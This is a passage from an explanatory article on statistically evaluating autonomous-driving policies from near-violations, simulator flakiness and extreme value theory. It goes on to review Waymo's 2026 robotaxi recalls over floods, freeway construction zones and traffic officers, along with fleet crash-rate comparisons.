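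Counting collisions alone would separate the two policies much less well. A has a 98% chance of completing 20 runs without a collision and B has a 44% chance, so a collision-free record favours A by only 2.2 to one. Most of the 17-to-one ratio comes from the low number of near-violations, since B would be expected to have about four in 20 runs.

The probability that the policy is A depends on both the ratio of 17 to one and how likely A and B were before the test. If the tester thought them equally likely beforehand, the probability of A is now 94%. If the tester had good reason to think B ten times as likely, it is only 63%. Both figures assume that the real policy is either A or B, and it may be neither.

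The calculation multiplies the chances for separate runs, which is valid only if the runs are independent, meaning that once the tester knows which policy is driving, the result of one run doesn't help to predict the next. Suppose the 20 runs are five scenes repeated four times each, in a simulator that gives the same result every time a scene is repeated. If one scene produces a near-violation, the log shows four near-violations and 16 clean runs. Treating all 20 runs as independent favours B by about seven to one. But there are only five separate results, and one near-violation in five favours B by just 1.6 to one.

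### Simulators that give different results for the same test

Repeating a run exactly can also be difficult. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that repeated CARLA tests varied significantly even with the same starting conditions and sequence of events. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026), 30 repeats of the same run in another simulator differed even with sensor noise switched off. The parts of that simulator run asynchronously, so small variations in computing time change the result.

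Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often the variation changes a verdict. They generated random tests for five combinations of simulator and driving system, and ran each test ten times. In one test, the car avoided a bicycle in one run and hit it in another. The share of tests that both passed and failed depended on the setup and the rule:

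| Setup | Keeping to the lane | Keeping clear of other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in controller | 6% | 6% |
| CARLA, Pylot (modular) | 1% | 6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end) | 40% | 4% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 66% | 74% |
| BeamNG, lane-keeping competition | 1% | – |

The Transfuser figures come from 100 tests and the others from 1,000 each. Transfuser is the only end-to-end policy in the table, so the figures do not show that such policies are always less repeatable.

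Amini and colleagues argue against discarding inconsistent tests as simulator faults, after watching videos of 40 such tests from the first two setups. In 28 of them, the runs differed in ordinary ways, such as whether the car set off again after a red light. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning round. Only one broke the laws of physics, when the streets disappeared from under the car. The 11 unstable cases need more caution than the 28 ordinary ones, because a car that spins for no visible reason may reveal a fault in the simulator rather than in the driving system.

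A test that passes once can fail when repeated. When the team ran each random Pylot test once, Pylot broke the rule on keeping clear of other vehicles in 19 tests. When they ran each test ten times and kept the worst result, it broke the rule in 66. In a setup like this, a single run would therefore miss roughly 70% of the tests that can fail. A narrow pass is especially unreliable because even a small difference between runs can turn it into a collision.

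In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran each of the 220 Bench2Drive routes ten times with TransFuser++. The number of infractions varied on 96 routes (43.6%), and 46 of those had three or more different outcomes. Some of these changes need not affect a verdict, such as an extra warning for slow driving. Slow driving was the most variable infraction, but collisions with other vehicles came second. The results for stop signs did not vary.

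On one motorway route, the outcome depended on where a neighbouring car was when it cut in. In one run, it accelerated ahead of the test car and cut in, causing a severe collision that ended the drive. In another run with the same policy and scenario file, it cut in while still behind, and the test car recovered from a gentler collision and finished. Osikowicz and colleagues also point to a known fault in how this version of CARLA detects collisions, which may explain some of the variation. A pass in which the cars nearly touched could therefore be a collision that the simulator failed to record.

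Other simulators are almost perfectly repeatable. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with its own driving policy, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave varying results. Rerunning a narrow pass there will nearly always produce the same narrow pass. This rules out random variation in the simulator but gives little indication of what would happen if the traffic were slightly different.

Repeated runs in CARLA can differ almost from the start or match exactly for much of a scene. In the Bench2Drive study, runs of nearly all routes began to differ within the first few observations. But when Bulat and colleagues ran one scene five times with the same seed, the runs matched exactly until a collision and only then diverged, with final driving scores of either 53.7 or 32.2. In a scene like that, reruns with the same seed would repeat everything up to a close call, so they would add no evidence about whether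 the policy avoided a violation by luck. Testers should check how much the logs differ before they count reruns as independent.

### Whether near-violations predict crashes

Most of the evidence on whether close calls predict crashes comes from human drivers. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used data from the 100-Car study, which recorded people's everyday driving with cameras and sensors. The data included 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes. Drivers with more near-crashes also had more crashes. In the paper's model, each additional near-crash was associated with a 23% higher crash frequency, so a driver with five near-crashes would have about 2.9 times the crash frequency of a driver with none.

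Crashes and near-crashes had a similar number of contributing factors, such as tiredness or an icy road, but drivers reacted differently. They took evasive action in 95% of the near-crashes and 66% of the crashes. When the conflict was with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but only 5 of 14 crashes. Part of the difference follows from the definition, because an event counts as a near-crash only if it involves a rapid evasive manoeuvre. Another driver, a pedestrian or even an animal can make that manoeuvre, so a driver can have near-crashes that others prevented from becoming crashes.

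A learned policy that fails to notice an obstacle does not react to it at all, even late. In Fail2Drive, TransFuser++ drove into a wall without braking. A policy with this weakness could have few near-violations on ordinary roads and still crash at the first such obstacle.

The ratio of crashes to near-crashes also changed with road surface, road shape and traffic density. A tester who applies the ratio from dry roads to icy ones could badly misjudge the number of crashes. Guo and colleagues found that adding near-crashes to the crash data made their estimates of each factor's risk more precise but always lower, so they treat such estimates as a minimum.

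How well near-crashes stand in for crashes may also depend on severity. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) used manual severity ratings for 2,000 near-crashes from a larger American study. It supports using near-crashes to study crash risk for moderate and severe events, but calls for more work on the most extreme crashes, which are the most important ones to predict in a safety case.

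Evidence from roads is similar but varies a great deal by place. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking recorded through Android Auto, Google's in-car phone software, with ten years of police-reported crashes. Road segments with more hard braking had higher crash rates in Virginia and California, after allowing for the type of road and features such as ramps. The coefficient was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the model uses the natural logarithm of the braking rate, as its table suggests, doubling the rate of hard braking is associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. The braking data cover a much shorter and more recent period than the crash data. The study is useful for finding dangerous places, but it does not test whether a driver who brakes hard more often than others on the same road will crash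 more often.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, criticise the use of time to collision as a measure of crash risk. They say there is no agreement on which values signal danger, except very low ones, and that many events below 1.5 seconds end safely. They add that the measure's relationship with crashes varies with the traffic, the threshold and the study design. They conclude that such measures can rank events by severity but cannot reliably estimate absolute risk.

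By that argument, the 1.2 seconds in the van example is good evidence that the run was closer than one with 3 seconds, but poor evidence about the policy's crash rate. Li and colleagues still propose using near misses, by recreating them in simulation and changing the circumstances slightly to see which would have become crashes.

### Estimating a crash rate with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that uses the pattern of less rare extremes to estimate how often very rare ones occur. Engineers use it, for example, to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. In traffic, the extremes are small safety margins, and a crash happens when the margin reaches zero.

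There are two common ways to choose the data. The block method divides the driving into equal periods and keeps only the lowest margin from each. The threshold method keeps every event in which the margin falls below a warning limit. In either case, a program fits a curve to the selected margins and extends it to zero.

The threshold method shows how much depends on the shape of that curve. For a warning limit u, the estimated share of dips that reach zero is

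share = (1 + ξ × u / σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the typical depth of a dip, and the shape ξ determines how quickly deeper dips become rare. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−u / σ). When ξ is negative, dips have a maximum depth, and the share is zero beyond it.

Suppose a policy's time to collision dips below 1.5 seconds in 2% of runs, and σ is 0.3 seconds.

| Shape ξ | Share of dips that reach zero | Crashes per 10,000 runs |
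|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0% | 0 |
| 0 | 0.67% | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.1% | 6.3 |

With only 50 dips, a tester usually could not tell these three shapes apart, so the same data could lead to an estimate of either no crashes or six per 10,000 runs. This difficulty underlies another objection in *Simulating the Unseen*, that the method relies on strong assumptions about the tail that are hard to check.

The choice of data matters as well. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, note that the threshold method is very sensitive to the chosen limit. It also needs a rule for grouping readings, because one close call can produce many low values in a row. They prefer the block method, which needs a block length instead of a limit. Anis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, used 20-second blocks of recordings from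 Waymo vehicles. Such short blocks provide many values from little driving, but the theory strictly describes long blocks, and 20 seconds may contain only one encounter. The 2024 paper evaluates its models mainly by how well they fit the near misses, which does not show that the predicted crashes would happen.

A crash estimate based on near-violations also depends on the safety measure. Suppose a policy often drives parallel to parked cars, 10 cm away from them. A curve fitted to distance may predict frequent scrapes, while one fitted to time to collision may predict none, because the car is never on a collision course. Even a two-dimensional time to collision can miss some crashes. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, simulated 30 cut-ins by a lorry with a semitrailer, 15 of which ended in a sideswipe. An existing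 two-dimensional formula identified 7 of the 15 sideswipes, and a new formula that allows for the angle of the trailer identified 14. A crash estimate based on the older formula would use data that omitted about half of these sideswipes.

In the 2025 study of 28 sites along a road in Miami, the risk of a collision between vehicles on open stretches depended on their relative speed, distance and braking, while the risk of hitting a kerb or median there depended mainly on distance. Anis and colleagues define crash risk as the chance that the time to collision falls below a preset critical value. If that value is above zero, the calculated risk includes some events that would end without contact.

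Extreme value theory gives a tester at best a rough estimate of the violation rate, and a single near-violation is far too little data for it. Calculating the rate with several limits and at least two measures would show how much the estimate depends on those choices.

### How people judge a close call

People can take the same near miss as proof of safety or as a warning. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who did not. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined why, in experiments about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger next time and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster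 that almost happened took more.

A test report can easily lead readers to either interpretation, although the experiments did not involve driving logs. "The car joined the road without a collision" and "the van had to brake to avoid a crash" both accurately describe the opening example, but an engineer who reads only the first description has no reason to investigate.

In the example of policies A and B, a lone near-violation is evidence that the policy being tested is B, which has 40 times A's collision rate. Becoming more confident because of that run is therefore a mistake. Only the clean runs around it can justify more confidence.

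### How to follow up a narrow pass

The easiest check is to recalculate the margin from the simulator's exact positions, using shorter time steps and a second safety measure. If the near-violation disappears, it was a measurement error, and the tester can skip further runs.

After a near-violation, the tester can repeat the scene with new random seeds. Suppose the van's starting distance averages 20 m and typically varies by 3 m between seeds, everyone else behaves as before, and the car collides in about 16% of runs. The chance of seeing no collision is then 42% in five reruns but only 3% in 20. The tester should fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping after a streak of good results makes the policy look safer than it is.

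Reruns can take a lot of computing time. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test's margins would vary between runs, which could help a tester decide which tests to rerun. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.82 and 0.96 in three setups. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* takes a simpler approach, running every case five times and recording how often each verdict occurs. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) compares two simulators, on the reasoning that a verdict is more reliable when they agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if both simulators simplify the same thing, such as tyre grip.

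Next, the tester can vary the severity in small steps on both sides of the original value. Bulat and colleagues did this with the gap between two parked cars, testing 12 widths from 3.64 m down to zero with three seeds at each. They recorded how often a policy tried to get through and how often it succeeded without contact. To show the uncertainty, they repeatedly resampled the runs at each width and recalculated the width at which a policy's behaviour changed.

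TFv6 tried to pass in about half of its runs at a width of 2.82 m and passed cleanly in about half at 2.84 m. At the four widths that were too narrow, it always stopped. BridgeDrive started passing cleanly in at least half of its runs at a similar width, 2.90 m, but it tried to pass at every width, even when the parked cars touched, and pushed one of them up to 55 m. A single pass at 2.9 m would look much the same for both policies, so only the narrower gaps show that TFv6 usually stops when it cannot fit and BridgeDrive does not.

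To find out who prevented the crash, the tester can replay the scene with the other road users unable to yield. The policy must keep making its own decisions in the replay, because it might accelerate harder when the van doesn't slow down. The table combines this replay with a change in the van's starting distance, assuming the test car accelerates at 2 m/s² every time.

| Van's starting distance | Smallest gap, van brakes | Smallest gap, van cannot yield |
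|---|---|---|
| 16 m | Collision | Collision |
| 18 m | 1 m | Collision |
| 20 m | 3 m | Collision |
| 24 m | 7 m | Collision |
| 26 m | 9 m | 1 m |

When the van brakes, the policy seems to have a few metres to spare at 20 m. If the van does not brake, the policy needs more than 25 m. A collision in the second column of gaps does not necessarily make the policy unsafe, since real drivers do slow down for merging cars. But a car leaving a side road should not rely on a van with priority to brake. The tester can also delay the van's reaction instead of removing it. At 20 m, the van has to start braking within about 1.8 seconds to avoid a collision, which leaves little time for a driver who is looking elsewhere.

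The tester should report the lowest margin from every run, the number of runs and the number of collisions. The single lowest margin across all runs is a poor summary because it tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so the tester cannot fairly compare the lowest margin from 100 runs with the lowest from 20.

The distribution of margins should be estimated from the reruns alone. The tester chose to repeat the original run because its margin was small, so including it would make the policy look worse than it is. For the same reason, the reruns will usually have larger margins even if the policy and the scene are unchanged, so larger margins do not by themselves show that the policy has improved.

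## Abnormal events met by robotaxis in service

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, sometimes meet the kinds of situations that testers simulate, such as a flooded lane or a road closed for repairs. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. Waymo filed at least four of these recall reports in 2026. Since Waymo owns all the cars, a recall usually means new software or new limits on where they drive.

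### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt (The Washington Times, 2026).

The car noticed the danger and still made the wrong decision, as TransFuser++ did on a blocked road in Fail2Drive. Tests with noisy camera images or thinned lidar scans would probably not have exposed this fault. A tester would have needed a scene with deep water on a fast road to find it.

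The same day, Waymo used weather limits and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The limits make a car less likely to meet a flood but don't change what it does when it meets one, and Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May. That month, Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The first limits may have been too narrow.

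### Construction zones on freeways

The second recall followed two groups of events. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to help the cars recognise closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up in a construction zone while police chased it.

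In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two possible causes for its cars driving between the cones of a freeway construction zone. The software may have failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. With the second cause, a car could detect the cones correctly and still drive between them to avoid another hazard.

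Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May and began installing new software on 16 June. The update was meant to help cars recognise construction zones more reliably, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also enabled remote staff to give more help to cars that entered a closure. All 3,871 recalled vehicles had the software by 29 June, and public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports.

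### California's freeway bar and the November recalls

After the update, Waymo cars still entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

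On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo also stopped offering freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but it continued rides on city streets and freeway tests with trained staff at the wheel.

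Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. The second recall follows a collision on 8 May, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. A simulation of this fault would have to hide the officer after the signal and check whether the car still obeyed the signal.

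| Recall | Vehicles | What happened | Collisions and injuries | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | A car drove into flood water | Car swept away, nobody hurt | Weather and map limits; final remedy still in development in May |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries in April and May | No injuries reported | New software by 29 June |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 entries in October and November | None, according to Waymo | No freeway trips; no final remedy by 30 November |
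| Officers directing traffic | 4,488 | A car moved off after losing sight of an officer | One collision | New software by 6 November |

The 13 entries before the June update and 11 after it do not show whether the update helped. To compare the rates, outsiders would need to know how far the cars drove on freeways and how many closures they met in each period.

The entries were not independent either. Seven of the events happened on one day, and three on each of two others. The cars run the same software, so a layout that one car handles badly is likely to cause problems for the next. CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024) reports an earlier case in Phoenix, in which two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and both cars wrongly predicted how the pickup would move.

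In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Austin's school district listed 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo said it had fixed the software, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had failed. Most of the violations had happened after the update, according to CNA's *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

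### Why an event without a collision can be a defect

Waymo's filings on the flood and the first construction-zone events mention no collisions or injuries, but do not rule them out. They describe only the risks of losing control in a flood and of more likely collisions in a construction zone. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* found no reports of injuries or deaths in the construction-zone events. A newspaper report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, found no incident related to freeway construction in NHTSA's crash data for Phoenix, even though six of the entries into construction zones happened there.

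Under US law, a fault counts as a safety defect if it creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, so a company can recall vehicles before a crash happens, as a carmaker would if it found that brakes might fail. Waymo estimated that all the vehicles in its flood and construction-zone recalls had the defect, although only a few had been involved in an event.

A car that drove through a construction zone without hitting anything would meet a criterion that counts only collisions, but would violate one that requires it to stay out of closed lanes. The cars may also have come close to a collision, but the filings do not record how near they were to workers or equipment.

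The lack of injuries is weak evidence that these events were harmless. The two freeway recalls list 24 entries, none with an injury. If the entries were independent, the 3/N rule would put the upper limit on the injury rate at one in eight entries. Because they came in clusters, the true limit is higher.

A collision does not prove a defect. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation, and its *ODI Resume* (2026) lists one injury. An investigator of such a collision has to consider whether a careful driver could have avoided the child.

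### Other operators and cars that stop in the road

The most serious case involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In San Francisco in 2023, another car hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise car then struck and dragged the same person. CNN reports that state and federal agencies found Cruise had not been open about the dragging. Cruise lost its permits to test in California, stopped testing across the country and recalled its software. A simulated test that ends at the first contact would have missed the dragging, so some tests need to continue after a collision.

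NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Opening an investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect in the vehicle.

Some failures leave cars standing still. CBS News reports that Waymo cars shut down during a power outage in San Francisco, but does not give the cause. Dark traffic lights and a lost network connection are both plausible causes, and each would need different tests. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reports that disabled Waymo cars probably contributed to heavy congestion in the city on 4 July. The mayor then asked state regulators for rules on robotaxis during large events and emergencies.

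A power cut can affect many robotaxis at once. Stopping may be the safest choice for one car that cannot determine how to proceed, but if all the affected cars stop in traffic, they can block streets that fire engines and ambulances need. Testing one car at a time would not reveal this problem.

### How a low crash rate and repeated failures can both be true

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had about 182 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 per million miles for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The reduction was 95% for crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

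The size of the reduction depends partly on how Waymo estimated the human rate. It adjusted that rate for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%.

A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by car insurers, also found that driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The study covered 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In Austin, however, the overall crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports these results.

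These averages are weak evidence of how the cars behave in rare conditions. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 involves a condition that the software handles so badly that the car has an injury crash every 300 miles, about 5,000 times Waymo's average rate. In a million miles, a car would drive 10 miles in this condition and have about 0.03 injury crashes there. The overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.70 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%.

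The comparison also leaves out most of the events behind the recalls. It counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car, so it omits cases where the car drives through a closed lane without a collision. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% figure is not evidence about freeway driving.

A large fleet often meets rare conditions. Waymo logged about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June. A situation that comes up once in a million miles would have occurred about 50 times in that period, while a person who drives 850,000 miles in a lifetime would meet it about once. Waymo's cars can therefore be much safer than human drivers on ordinary city streets and still fail repeatedly in a rare situation that most drivers would handle.

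Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down such cases, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The insurance institute's president, David Harkey, also warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of robotaxis. Publishing how many closures, floods and stopped school buses the cars met, and how many they handled correctly, would give a failure rate for each condition.

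### What the public records leave out

Waymo tests its software before release, but the public does not know which freeway stress tests the software had passed before these events. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* describes millions of miles of freeway testing, along with closed-course tests and simulations of difficult merges, motorcyclists riding between lanes and vehicle malfunctions at high speed, but gives no pass rates.

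Waymo knew that such events could cause difficulty. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, one of Waymo's engineering directors, said at the freeway launch in November 2025 that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. The tests may have left out the layouts that later caused trouble, or the simulated versions may have been easier than the real ones. Or the software may have failed some of these tests and Waymo judged the risk acceptable.

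The recalls are also only indirect evidence about learned driving policies, because Waymo's system is not purely an end-to-end policy. Its filings also describe maps, limits on where and when the cars may drive, and remote staff who can assist the cars. In Phoenix, road authorities had planned the closures in advance, so an up-to-date map could have kept the cars away even if the software missed the signs. Engineers could find out which part failed by replaying the sensor recordings and changing one part of the system at a time, but this requires data and software Waymo has not made public.
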